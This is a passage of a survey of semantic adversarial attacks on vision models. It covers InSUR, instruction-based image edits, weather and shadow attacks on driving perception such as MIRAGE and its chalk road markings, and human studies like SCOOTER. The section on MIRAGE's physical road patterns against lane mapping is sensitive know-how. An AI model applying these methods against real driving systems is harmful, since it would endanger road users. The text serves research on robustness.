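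Pictures optimized against ResNet also fooled eleven other classifiers, including two with adversarial training, 86% to 92% of the time. The classifiers may all share a weakness, but some of the pictures may also be unclear to people.

### Reducing the uncertainty of an instruction

*Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* addresses three ways text leaves a picture undetermined: many pictures fit the same words, the words leave out most of the scene, and the boundary of a class can be vague. Its method, InSUR, generates pictures from text rather than editing a given one.

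The first problem makes the gradient unstable. Early in denoising, a one-step estimate of the finished picture is rough, so changes that seem to fool the classifier may have no effect later. Sending the gradient through every step is more accurate, but it can exploit weaknesses in the diffusion model itself, so that the picture no longer fits the text. InSUR's sampler, ResAdv-DDIM, takes a few large denoising jumps to preview the picture:

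$$g(x_t)=\underbrace{f_{\Delta_1}\circ\cdots\circ f_{\Delta_k}}_{k\text{ jumps}}(x_t),\qquad k\le4$$

Here each $f_{\Delta_i}$ is a DDIM step that covers a large range of noise levels. The classifier receives the preview $g(x_t)$, the attack adjusts $x_t$ to make the classifier's answer worse, and the sampler then takes one normal step from the adjusted $x_t$. A second denoising runs alongside without the attack, and the attacked image is kept within a fixed L2 distance of the unattacked one.

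When the attack used gradients from one classifier, ViT-B, its average success rate over six classifiers rose from 43.3% without the preview to 54.7% with one jump and 60.1% with up to four jumps. The time per picture rose from 4.5 to 7.9 seconds.

Masked guidance deals with the missing scene. A prompt such as "canoe" tends to produce uniform backgrounds, which leaves the attack little to work with. InSUR applies the prompt fully in the middle of the picture and weakly or not at all near the edges:

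$$\epsilon=(1-M)\odot\epsilon_{\text{no text}}+M\odot\epsilon_{\text{text}}$$

The prompt has its full effect when the mask value $M$ is 1 and no effect when it is 0. Removing the prompt's influence at the edges raised the success rate from 48.3% to 52.3% under a tight distance limit but made no difference under a loose one.

The third part of InSUR changes which classifier errors count as a successful attack. ImageNet separates great white sharks from tiger sharks, and confusing the two is a much smaller error than calling a shark a boat. InSUR therefore uses WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific, to find a broader category for each ImageNet label. People first remove categories that are too broad, and the program then picks the most specific remaining categories that contain several labels. For a canoe, the prompt becomes "Realistic image of boat, specifically,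 canoe", and the attack succeeds only if the classifier's answer is not a boat of any kind.

InSUR also requires every attack to produce an ordinary version of each picture. As in the SCOOTER definition, a success counts only if the classifier gets the ordinary version right. The attacks in the table use gradients from ResNet-50, and their success rates are averages over six classifiers. The last column gives the LPIPS distance between the ordinary and attacked pictures in the test with ImageNet labels.

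| Method | Success, ImageNet labels | Success, broader categories | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM (pixel noise) | 41.5% | 22.8% | 0.201 |
| AdvDiff | 4.9% | 1.8% | 0.046 |
| SD-NAE | 47.4% | 31.8% | 0.457 |
| VENOM | 34.4% | 34.9% | 0.023 |
| InSUR | 62.0% | 47.9% | 0.031 |

Most methods did much worse with the broader categories, which suggests that many of their earlier successes were confusions between similar classes. The prompts and the goal of the optimization also changed, so the drop isn't an exact count of those confusions. SD-NAE's large LPIPS distance shows that moving a word's embedding alters most of the picture.

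The taxonomy makes scoring fairer, but it can't show when an edit has changed the picture's true class. If the attack turned a canoe into a floating log, "log" would still count as a wrong answer. InSUR's small LPIPS distances make such a large change less likely, but nobody labelled the pictures to check.

InSUR also had some success against vision-language models that had to choose between four kinds of vehicle. Using gradients from a small CLIP model, it fooled LLaVA-1.5 on 22.2% of pictures and Qwen2.5-VL on 35.1%, compared with 11.1% and 16.2% without the preview. These percentages are consistent with a test of only about 40 pictures.

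### When the words don't protect the label

When an instruction names an attribute that helps define an image's class, an edit that follows the instruction changes the correct label. Liu and colleagues also tested Instruct2Attack on Places365, which sorts photographs by type of scene and has separate classes for mountains and snowy mountains. If the editor adds snow to a mountain as instructed and the classifier answers "snowy mountain", the classifier is right, but the attack still counts as a success.

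With vision-language models, the correct answer also depends on the question. Painting a red car blue changes the answer to "What colour is the car?" but not to "What vehicle is this?". *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) uses edits that change the answer to make training data. A language model writes an instruction to change one object or attribute so that the original answer becomes false and another option becomes true. The editor Qwen-Image-3.0 produced edits for 4,396 of 5,079 pictures. An attack that kept the old answers as labels would count every correct response to these edited pictures as an error.

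If an image editor doesn't make the requested change, a tester who assumes it did may count a model's correct answer as wrong. For example, an animal that was supposed to have five legs may still have four. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), the instructions specify unusual features, such as an animal with the wrong number of legs. The share of pictures that had to be rejected is consistent with generators tending to produce familiar features, though some were rejected because they were ambiguous or of poor quality.

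An optimizer can also add changes that the prompt didn't request. In InSUR's examples, the attack added fog to a picture of a castle and altered the light in one of a jellyfish. Both images still match their labels, but nothing in the prompts would have prevented changes that made the labels wrong.

Even without an attack, an editor may alter more than it should. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) controls for this by instructing Qwen-Image-Edit to preserve a picture's content and mapping where the output still differs. Instruct2Attack's tests have no such control, so they can't separate the effect of the snow from the effect of passing a photograph through the editor.

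For local edits, *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) checks where the changes fall. A detector finds the object named in the instruction, a second network outlines it, and the method compares colour, edges and structure inside and outside the outline. This would catch a change to a dog's ears when the instruction mentioned only its collar. The check is much less useful for edits such as snow or night, which should change the whole picture.

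Asking a vision-language model to inspect the edit is another option, but *EditInspector* (2025) found that the leading models of the time were poor at it.

### Attacks with newer editors

Few attacks seem to optimize the edits of current instruction-following editors. Many of these editors are commercial services that provide no gradients, so an attacker would have to search over instructions or random seeds, much as Zhu and colleagues searched over prompts. Researchers have mostly used the editors for tests without optimization. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025), for example, used FLUX.1 Kontext Max and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image to alter things mentioned in five vision-language models' explanations of their answers. The edits were meant to test whether the explanations were faithful, not to attack the models, and the choice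 of editor made little difference to the scores.

Some attacks use written instructions without editing any attribute. In *DarkLLM* (2026), the instruction describes the attacker's goal, such as making a segmentation model find no objects, and the system adds pixel noise to achieve it.

Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, use FLUX, an image generator that can also redraw part of a picture from a prompt. They found that strong guidance from a classifier distorts the main subject. They therefore add a second, less prominent object, the carrier, to the background. At every step, the attack scales the whole gradient to a fixed size, so a carrier that affects the classifier takes up part of the change. If the gradient has length 3 on the subject and 4 on the background, the subject receives 3/5 of the fixed size. Adding a carrier with a gradient of length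 12 reduces that to 3/13.

This calculation assumes that adding the carrier doesn't change the other gradients, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee that the subject is well preserved. They also compared attacked and clean pictures and ran a blinded human study, and they report that the original subject remained the main content.

The carrier can make the attacker's chosen answer partly true, however. In one version it belongs to the target class, so the classifier's answer names something that is really in the picture. Transfer improved as the carrier came to resemble the target class more. Jiang and colleagues explain this with a lower limit on the probability of transfer:

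$$T\ge1-\frac{2\bar\kappa}{\gamma^2}$$

Here $\bar\kappa$ bounds how far real classifiers differ on average from an ideal one, and $\gamma$ is the ideal classifier's margin in favour of the target class. The limit applies only when $\gamma$ is positive, meaning the ideal classifier also chooses the target class. The limit therefore guarantees transfer only for pictures that belong to that class.

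## Weather, shadows and wet roads in driving scenes (2018–2026)

Snow can change an image's correct label from "mountain" to "snowy mountain", but ordinary weather barely changes the steering angle, lane map or object motion that a driving system should output. Changing the weather also adds no road users, whereas Qiu and colleagues inserted cars into street scenes. Researchers can therefore look for errors by changing the weather in a recorded scene, and at first they did so without any optimization.

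### Changing the weather to test steering

*DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) used UNIT, an image-translation network that learns from unpaired pictures. UNIT has an encoder and a generator for each kind of weather, and the encoders share one latent space. Encoding a sunny frame and decoding it with the snow generator should therefore give the same road in snow. UNIT is trained with the same there-and-back penalty as StarGAN. The sunny frames came from highway videos released by Udacity, an online education company, and the snow and rain frames came from two YouTube videos.

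The test needs no correct steering angles. It compares a steering network's answer $N(x)$ for the sunny frame with its answer for the translated frame $G(x)$, and counts an inconsistency if

$$|N(G(x))-N(x)|>\varepsilon$$

Zhang and colleagues counted inconsistent frames for three networks from a Udacity competition.

| Network | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
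|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

In rain, every one of Autumn's inconsistent steering angles was off by more than 40°. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does badly because it has no memory of earlier frames, but it computes how the pixels have moved between frames and steers by that motion. UNIT translates each frame separately, so the rain texture may flicker from one frame to the next, and Autumn would treat the flicker as motion. Some of these failures may therefore come from the test rather than the weather.

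Consistency is also not the same as correctness, since a network that always steered straight ahead would pass.

### Optimizing fog, rain and snow

Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020), in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, turned this kind of test into an attack. They trained CycleGAN, another translation network for unpaired pictures, to add fog, and included the steering error in its loss:

$$L=(1-\alpha)L_{\text{CycleGAN}}+\alpha\big(\theta-|N(G(x))-N(x)|\big)$$

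The right-hand term falls as the fog pushes the steering angle further from its original value. They set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and $\theta$, the smallest deviation they wanted, to 0.5 radians, or about 29°. In the formula as printed, $\theta$ is a constant that can't affect the gradient. But they report that $\theta=0$ ruined the images and $\theta=0.5$ did not, so either the formula leaves something out or the training runs differed by chance.

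One steering network's angle in adversarial fog differed from its angle in ordinary CycleGAN fog by an average of 1.09 radians (62°), and another's differed by 0.76 radians (44°). Comparing the two kinds of fog separates the effect of the optimization from the effect of fog in general. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.5 ruined the images. Ten people who had not seen the sunny originals judged the adversarial fog realistic about 48% of the time, but they were not asked which way they would steer.

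Training the first steering network on such images reduced its deviation from 1.81 to 0.17 radians. However, the test fog came from the same generator as the training images, and Dunn and colleagues had found that this kind of defence fails once the attacker retrains the generator.

In *Adversarial Rain Attack and Defensive Deraining for DNN Perception* (2020), Zhai, Juefei-Xu and colleagues drew rain without a trained generator. Their program scatters bright dots over an empty image and adds up shifted copies of each dot to form streaks, like the blur of a falling drop in a camera exposure. It then adds the streaks to the photograph. The attack adjusts the dots, the direction of the shift and the weights of the copies to mislead a classifier or an object detector.

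The method changes only the pixels covered by rain streaks, so the edit is very faithful to the photograph. But each drop has its own brightness and weights, which gives the optimizer far more freedom than adjusting only the rain's intensity and direction would. The method also doesn't model wet roads or the way drops bend light.

*Distracting Downpour* (Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn, 2023) compares eight earlier weather attacks. Only one, a haze attack from 2021, accounted for scene depth, and none kept the weather consistent from one frame to the next. The paper's own attack needed both because it targets models that estimate optical flow, which is how far each pixel moves between two video frames.

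The attack places 3,000 snowflakes in the 3D scene. A flake at depth $d$, in front of or behind a surface at depth $D$, has the visibility

$$V=\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta(d-D)}}$$

which is close to 1 in front of the surface and close to 0 behind it. The constant $\beta$ sets how sharp the transition is. Because this function is smooth, gradients can pass through it. The program draws each flake in both frames from its 3D position, so that it falls plausibly even when the camera moves. The optimizer then adjusts positions, colours and transparency to make the network report no motion at all, with a penalty for moving flakes far from their random starting points.

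The table shows how much the predicted motion changed, in pixels, on frames from the animated film *Sintel*. The more accurate networks are nearer the bottom.

| Network | Random snow | Optimized snow | Strongest pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpyNet | 6.75 | 9.94 | 7.83 |
| FlowNet2 | 11.95 | 16.83 | 11.77 |
| RAFT | 5.03 | 10.32 | 12.96 |
| GMA | 4.14 | 9.85 | 12.83 |
| FlowFormer | 3.27 | 7.10 | 14.68 |

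Random snow alone produced between 40% and 70% of the change. The accurate networks were more robust than the others to snow but less robust to pixel noise, so robustness to one is weak evidence of robustness to the other.

Some of the measured change may reflect the snowflakes' own motion rather than error. The measure compares each prediction with the same network's prediction for the clear scene, so it counts a correctly tracked flake as an error. Schmalfuss and colleagues found that the accurate networks detect single flakes, while the others spread a flake's motion over a wide area. However, a network that reports no motion while the whole scene is moving is certainly wrong.

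Retraining RAFT with random snow in half of the *Sintel* frames reduced the effect of optimized snow from 9.93 pixels to 3.76 and slightly improved accuracy on ordinary *Sintel* frames. The retraining didn't help against fog.

### How MIRAGE edits a street

Schmalfuss and colleagues point out that nobody can arrange snowflakes. People can, however, change how a road surface looks. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes strips of sunlight that lane detectors wrongly detect as painted lines. MIRAGE, the method Wang, Song and colleagues present in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026), uses a diffusion model to search for such patterns.

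MIRAGE attacks MapTR, a model that uses images from six cameras around a car to draw an overhead map of lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings. A planner then uses the map to choose a path. MIRAGE is designed to make MapTR miss real boundaries (removal) and add boundaries that don't exist (injection). The correct map is the label, so an edit preserves the label only if the road layout stays the same and remains visible.

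MIRAGE edits the pictures with MagicDrive, a version of Stable Diffusion that generates matching views for all six cameras. Left to itself, MagicDrive would invent a new street. MIRAGE therefore starts from the latent codes $z_0$ of the real pictures, which addresses the risk of ending up with an unrelated scene. It adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the codes and then mixes in noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_{t}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t}}\,(z_0+\delta)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t}}\,\epsilon,\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le 0.5$$

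The noise is random but stays fixed throughout the attack, because new noise in each round would change the problem the optimizer has to solve.

MagicDrive then runs only the last 6 of its 20 denoising steps, which keeps cars and buildings roughly in place but still lets the road surface change. Wang and colleagues call the encoding step "inversion", but it doesn't find the noise that would reproduce the photograph, so the output differs somewhat from the original even with $\delta=0$.

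A ControlNet is an additional network attached to a diffusion model. Here it makes the model less likely to change the road layout, for example by turning a two-lane road into a one-lane road, though such changes can still happen. It takes the correct map of the road as input and adds its own features to those of the denoising network at every step, which steers the picture towards the map.

The remaining risk is an edit that nobody could make to a real street, such as a warped building or an altered sky. MIRAGE discourages this with a CLIP direction loss:

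$$L_{\text{CLIP}}=1-\cos(d,t)+0.5\max\{0,\cos(d,n)\}$$

Here $d$ is the change in the pictures' CLIP embedding, $t$ is the embedding of "a road with shadows" or "a wet road surface", and $n$ is the embedding of a phrase about distorted cars, warped buildings and an unnatural sky. If $d$ has a cosine of 0.2 with $t$ and 0.1 with $n$, the loss is $1-0.2+0.05=0.85$. CLIP2Protect uses the difference between two phrases, but MIRAGE uses only one, so $t$ also contains whatever that phrase has in common with any description of a road and specifies the intended change less precisely.

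For removal, the attack lowers MapTR's confidence in everything it detects and scatters the points that make up its lines. For injection, it raises the confidence of the candidates nearest a chosen position, moves them onto a line across the road there, and suppresses competing detections. PGD adjusts $\delta$ for 30 rounds, which takes about eight minutes per scene. At the image size used, Stable Diffusion's codes for six views hold 127,200 numbers, so the search can change the images in many more ways than the labels "shadow" and "wet road" imply.

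### Results on nuScenes

Wang and colleagues tested each goal on 100 scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of drives recorded with six cameras. They compared MIRAGE with PGD on the pixels and with AdvPatch, which optimizes a patch at the roadside. All three attacks used MapTR's gradients. The A* path-search algorithm then planned a route on each resulting map. A false stop means the planned path ended more than 5 metres short of its destination or moved more than 3.5 metres sideways from the original path.

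| Outcome | Pixel PGD | AdvPatch | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal: boundary detections suppressed | 72.0% | 19.2% | 57.7% |
| Removal: planned path leaves the road | 55% | 39% | 52% |
| Removal: false stops | 34% | 20% | 33% |
| Injection: change in boundaries per scene | −1.82 | −0.06 | +1.88 |
| Injection: planned path leaves the road | 11% | 3% | 15% |
| Injection: false stops | 25% | 5% | 33% |

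Wang and colleagues also report that MIRAGE's removal attack corrupted 96% of planned paths. This figure means little, because it counts any path that received even a slightly worse score from the planner. By the same measure, AdvPatch corrupted 87% of paths in the injection test, even though it changed the number of boundaries by only 0.06 per scene.

Only MIRAGE raised the number of boundaries. PGD's failure to do so is surprising, because it had the same gradients and could change every pixel value. The count may partly explain this result, because the injection loss also suppresses competing detections. PGD could have added a false boundary in the right place while removing two real ones, which would lower the count.

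MIRAGE has a clearer advantage against defences that preprocess the images. The table gives the average number of boundaries MapTR detected per scene after a removal attack, compared with 8.14 without an attack.

| Attack | No defence | JPEG compression | Median filter | Diffusion purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel PGD | 2.28 | 5.45 | 7.01 | 6.99 |
| AdvPatch | 6.58 | 7.61 | 7.93 | 7.89 |
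| MIRAGE | 3.44 | 4.35 | 5.12 | 4.97 |

A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which removes isolated specks. It restored 80.7% of the detections that PGD had suppressed but only 35.7% of those that MIRAGE had suppressed. Purification worked better against injection, where it removed over three quarters of the false boundaries. None of the attacks was designed to withstand the defences, and a pixel attack designed to survive a median filter would probably have kept more of its effect.

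Wang and colleagues also tested the edited pictures on VAD, a driving model that plans its path directly from camera images and that the attack had never used. After removal attacks, VAD's planned path moved by an average of 0.54 metres with MIRAGE, slightly more than the 0.46 metres with each of the other two.

### Are these edits really shadows and wet roads?

Steering the edits towards a named attribute hardly affected the attack. In the next table, peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures, in decibels, how similar the pictures are. Pixel values typically differ by about 8 out of 255 at 30.5 decibels and by about 12 at 26.6 decibels.

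| CLIP direction | Removal: detections suppressed | Removal: PSNR | Injection: boundaries added | Injection: PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 30.5 | 20.9% | 26.8 |
| Shadows | 57.7% | 26.6 | 23.4% | 26.6 |
| Wet road | 53.8% | 26.7 | 23.9% | 26.6 |

With the CLIP term, removal was equally or slightly less successful, and the pictures were less similar. The term helped injection a little, perhaps because the edge of a shadow resembles a kerb. The 1.88 added boundaries in the main results come from the version without the term, where the loss does not directly reward shadows or wet roads.

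In a test on three scenes, MIRAGE still suppressed 45.5% of detections when the limit on $\delta$ was cut from 0.5 to 0.08. The PSNR was about 40 dB, so pixel values typically differed by 2 or 3 out of 255, far too little to add a visible shadow. Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder alone usually change a photograph more than that, so the PSNR presumably compares the attacked image with MagicDrive's unattacked output.

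Either very faint patterns are enough to fool MapTR, or passing the pictures through MagicDrive already hides many boundaries. Running MapTR on MagicDrive's output with $\delta=0$ would distinguish the two, but Wang and colleagues don't report this test.

The loss also doesn't require the edits to agree in 3D, so the six edited images may not fit any possible street. For example, a shadow that crosses from the front camera's view into the front-left camera's view may not continue at the same place on the road. Wang and colleagues say the views come out coherent because they share one map and one loss, but they don't measure coherence.

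Two vision-language models rated the pictures for realism, though how reliable their ratings are is a separate question. They rated 80% and 84% of MIRAGE's pictures as realistic, compared with 97% and 99% of unedited ones, 52% and 28% of PGD's, and at most 9% of AdvPatch's. Their ratings did not cover whether the road layout was still visible and unchanged. If MIRAGE made a kerb fade into the asphalt, the picture could still look realistic, and a person drawing the map might leave the kerb out too.

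### Failures in unedited scenes and on a real road

MapTR makes similar mistakes without an attack. It missed at least one boundary or divider in 97.5% of 6,008 unedited nuScenes samples, and 2.6 on average, though most of these misses were too small to affect the planner. Wang and colleagues ran the planner on 150 of the worst cases. The path left the road in 24% of those with the most missed elements and in 28% of those with both missed and false ones. Under MIRAGE's removal attack, the path left the road in 52% of randomly chosen scenes.

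The MIRAGE researchers found similar MapTR errors in about 20 minutes of their own driving footage, some of them near strong shadows. This makes it plausible that MIRAGE exploits a real weakness. But they picked the examples by hand and didn't measure whether MapTR fails more often in shadow or on wet roads, so these errors may have other causes.

Wang and colleagues also tested a coarse chalk copy of MIRAGE's patterns on a closed private road. With the removal pattern, MapTR missed the central divider but still detected both edges of the road. With the injection pattern, it detected a pedestrian crossing that didn't exist and a fragment of a false boundary. They present this as a proof of concept. They didn't test arbitrary chalk marks for comparison, so the results don't show whether the optimized shapes mattered.

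### Weather and material edits without optimization

Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, edited photographs without using the target models. Those models assign a class to every pixel, so the original labels stay valid only if an edit preserves the outline of every object. To change a single object, the editor restores the original latent code outside the object's mask at every denoising step. A ControlNet that takes the original labels as input helps preserve the outlines.

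Yin and colleagues say that GenVal, an earlier generator guided only by a label map and text, changed street layouts. This is a reason not to use ControlNet alone. Yin and colleagues' editor and MIRAGE both also start from the photograph.

The tests covered 13 models and used edited versions of two collections of everyday photographs, Pascal VOC and COCO. For each class, the overlap between the predicted and labelled areas is divided by the total area they cover, and a model's score is the average over classes.

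| Photographs | Pascal VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.4% | 44.6% |
| Put through the editor without a change | 83.2% | 43.9% |
| Object colour changed | 80.5% | 41.9% |
| Object material changed | 60.0% | 39.2% |
| Weather changed | 79.6% | 37.5% |
| Style changed | 76.2% | 35.6% |

The second row is the control that MIRAGE lacks. It shows that the editor alone lowers the score by about one percentage point, and new weather lowers it by a modest 4 to 6 points more. Similarly, in Instruct2Attack, ordinary snow barely affected a strong classifier until an optimizer was used.

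Changes of material did the most harm on Pascal VOC, but changes of weather and style did more on COCO, so Yin and colleagues' conclusion that material changes do the most harm doesn't hold for both datasets. Some of the harm may also come from class drift, where an edit changes what the object is. The example given to the language model that wrote their prompts turns a cat into a wooden cat sculpture, and one of the model's own prompts turns an aeroplane into a wooden model of one. A segmentation model that doesn't label a sculpture "cat" has arguably made no error. An edit may also change more than one attribute, since changing an object's material to wood may turn it brown.

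An attack's optimizer keeps any edit that fools the model, even one that makes the original label wrong. For their benchmark, Yin and colleagues instead discard doubtful images, partly by hand, and ignore any pixel on which a separate segmentation model does more than twice as badly as usual for that pixel's class. This filtering removes faulty edits but also some of the hardest valid ones, so the benchmark probably understates how much these changes affect models.

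Companies that build driving systems need faithful weather edits for training data, because an edited picture saves labeling work only if the old labels still fit it. In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025) blend a diffusion model's output with the source photograph to suppress invented details. In *AutoAWG*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) balance strong weather effects against preserving objects that matter for safety. *RealWeather* (2026) trains a video model with a penalty for altering such objects.

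When Yin and colleagues added their images with edited weather to the training data of one segmentation model, its average score on real photographs of rain, fog, snow and night rose from 47.0% to 51.0%. However, its score on ordinary street scenes fell from 67.9% to 63.5%.

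## What people see in the edited images (2018–2026)

Whether people still give an edited image its original label is a separate question from whether they think it looks unaltered. A recoloured photograph of a dog can look obviously edited and still show a dog. An edit that turns a wolf into a realistic husky fails as an attack because it changes the correct label. Studies often measure only one of these properties and report the result as if it covered both.

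### Whether the label held

Four research groups asked people to label images that had fooled a classifier. *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues, 2023) is the newest of these studies. Its attack, ScoreAG, steers a diffusion model with the target classifier's gradients and can either generate an image from scratch or start from a photograph. The table shows how often people gave the intended label.

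| Study | Images | Target classifier | How people judged | Intended label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Generated digits | Two certified networks | Majority of 5 | 86.6% and 88.8% |
| Dunn and colleagues | Generated digits | Certified network | Single judgements | 80% |
| Dunn and colleagues | Generated digits | Ordinary network | Single judgements | 90% |
| Poursaeed and colleagues | Scenes and objects, styles changed | Ordinary network | Majority of 3 | 98.7% |
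| Poursaeed and colleagues | Scenes and objects, noise changed | Ordinary network | Majority of 3 | 99.7% |
| Kollovieh and colleagues | Small generated photographs | Ordinary network | Majority of 60 | 70% |
| Kollovieh and colleagues | Small edited photographs | Ordinary network | Majority of 60 | 94% |

In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, the workers could also answer "N/A" if an image did not clearly show any class. As a check, they labelled real MNIST digits, and 99.6% of the majority votes were correct, so carelessness explains little of the disagreement.

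The very high figures from Poursaeed and colleagues have several likely causes. Their search stopped as soon as the classifier made a mistake, so it changed each image only slightly. The workers chose between 12 categories, such as bedrooms, cars and cats, which are hard to confuse. The classifier also had no special defences. Dunn and colleagues found that 20% of images optimized against a robust classifier lost their label, compared with 10% for an ordinary classifier, presumably because a robust classifier takes a larger change to fool.

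The most worrying result is that people correctly labelled only 70% of ScoreAG's attacked images, compared with 94% of the images that the same diffusion model generated without an attack. Kollovieh and colleagues kept only the attacked images that the classifier got wrong, and this filter alone could cause much of the drop. If 6 of every 100 generated images show the wrong object, and the classifier disagrees with the intended label on 20, including those 6, then the wrong objects make up 30% of the apparent successes.

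A control experiment by Dunn and colleagues supports this explanation. They took a GAN that they had not fine-tuned for attacks and collected the few images that the classifier misclassified. Only 66% of those still showed the intended digit. Fine-tuning raised the share to 80%, because it added genuine classifier errors to the cases where the generator had failed to draw the intended digit.

The ScoreAG percentages come from 50 images each, so the 70% is compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 81%. The 94% for edited photographs is also weak evidence about large edits, because the edits tested had an average L2 size of 0.68. On such tiny pictures, that means pixel values typically changed by about 3 out of 255, far less than they would if an edit dyed someone's hair or covered a street in snow.

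None of the four studies tested whether the edits preserved a person's identity. Poursaeed and colleagues write that their edits to faces did, but they base this on their own impression of the examples.

### Telling altered images from real ones

Most of the digits that Song and colleagues generated kept their label, but when workers saw one next to a real MNIST digit, they picked out the synthetic one 76.8% of the time for one certified network and 78.2% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing. Pixel perturbations large enough to fool the same networks about as often were easier to spot, at 92.9% and 87.6%.

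Dunn and colleagues made the task harder by hiding one generated digit among ten. Workers missed it 50% of the time when the target was the certified network and 60% when it was the ordinary one. Workers would have missed the generated digit 90% of the time if it had looked completely real.

Poursaeed and colleagues used unattacked StyleGAN images as a control. Workers judged 74.7% of these to be real photographs, compared with 74.3% after the noise attack and 70.8% after the style attack. The attacks therefore made the images only slightly less convincing. The workers also judged 2,400 real photographs, but the paper doesn't report those results, so it is unclear how much less convincing StyleGAN's unattacked images were than real photographs.

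SemanticAdv is the only attack on face recognition in this group. Qiu and colleagues showed 77 people an original face and an attacked version of it for two seconds, in random order, and then asked which looked more reasonable. The researchers used images optimized to the strictest threshold, where the changes are most visible. People chose the SemanticAdv image over the original in 39.14% of trials. In separate trials, they chose the Carlini-Wagner image over the original in 30.27%. When SemanticAdv images were optimized to a looser threshold, people chose them in 45.42% of trials.

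These results suggest that SemanticAdv's changes look less odd than the pixel attack's. People could evidently still tell the images apart some of the time. Qiu and colleagues describe both SemanticAdv results as close to the 50% expected from guessing, but even the closer one, 45.42%, falls short of 50% by more than twice their stated margin of error of 1.96 percentage points.

The word "reasonable" is also vague. A smile or smoother skin might win votes for an edited face with visible flaws. The test did not cover identity.

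### How SCOOTER measures an unaltered look

These studies used such different tasks that their percentages can't be compared. Fazlija and colleagues designed SCOOTER as a common test and applied it to six attacks, with 346 participants in total. Three of the attacks change colours. One is the hue-shift attack, and the other two, cAdv and Natural Color Fool (NCF), recolour separate regions of a picture. The other three, DiffAttack, ACA and AdvPP, use diffusion models. AdvPP fine-tunes its model on a photograph and then samples new versions of that photograph.

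Fazlija and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 that had been adversarially trained against pixel changes of up to 4 out of 255. They chose a robust network so that attacks could not succeed with invisible noise. They selected 2,966 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly, and checked by hand that none contained watermarks, filters or other signs of editing.

Participants first had to pass a test for colour blindness and show that they could recognise edited pictures. Each then rated 50 real photographs and 50 successful adversarial images from a single attack, mixed together, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Six hidden checks caught people who weren't paying attention. Participants were told to count unnatural colours, greyscale and unusually sharp edges as modifications.

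An attack passes if its images get nearly the same average rating as real photographs. An ordinary significance test can't establish this, because it assumes the two averages are equal and measures how badly the data fit that assumption. With only five participants, almost any attack would show "no significant difference" because there would be too little data to detect one.

SCOOTER therefore uses an equivalence test, which starts from the opposite assumption, that the averages differ by more than some margin. The data must then be strong enough to rule this out. If $g$ is the average rating of real images minus the average rating of edited ones, two separate tests have to reject

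$$g<-0.2\qquad\text{and}\qquad g>0.2$$

At the usual 5% level, this means the 90% confidence interval for $g$ must lie entirely between −0.2 and 0.2. Suppose real photographs average 0.90 and edited ones 0.85. If the interval for the difference runs from −0.05 to 0.15, the attack passes. With fewer participants, the interval might run from −0.15 to 0.25, and the attack would not pass even though the averages are the same.

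The margin of 0.2 comes from a simulation. Fazlija and colleagues drew millions of random groups of 50 participants from their first three experiments and found that a group's average rating of real photographs varied by up to about 0.2 in either direction. A smaller difference could therefore come from the choice of participants alone.

### All six attacks failed

| Attack | Type | Success against the network | Edited images | Real images | Difference |
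|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| Hue-shift attack | colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| ACA | diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| DiffAttack | diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

Even the smallest difference, 1.11 for AdvPP, is more than five times the margin of 0.2. The p-value for the upper limit was about 1.000 for every attack, which means that a test in the other direction would find the difference significantly larger than the margin. The attacks therefore didn't fail the equivalence test simply because the study was too small.

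On average, the diffusion attacks looked more natural than the colour attacks. However, the hue-shift attack, the oldest and simplest of the six, got a better rating than two of the three diffusion attacks.

The table suggests a trade-off between an attack's success rate and how real its images look, although the paper concludes that the two don't correlate. Ranking the six attacks by success and by the rating of their edited images gives a correlation of −0.83, so the attacks that fooled the network most often tended to look the least real. A seventh attack, which its designers optimized for transfer, fits this pattern, fooling the network on only 3.6% of photographs with images that averaged −0.52, level with AdvPP. Including it changes the correlation to −0.89. Seven attacks are a small sample, but a trade-off is plausible because larger changes give an attacker more ways to fool the network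 and are also easier for people to notice.

The ratings also depended on what else participants saw. Real photographs from the same collection averaged 1.03 when mixed with NCF's garish images but only 0.59 when mixed with AdvPP's. Participants in the AdvPP and ACA experiments also spent about two seconds longer on each picture. When the edits were subtle, people apparently began to doubt the real photographs too. The difference between the ratings of real and edited images is therefore a better basis for comparing attacks than the ratings of edited images alone.

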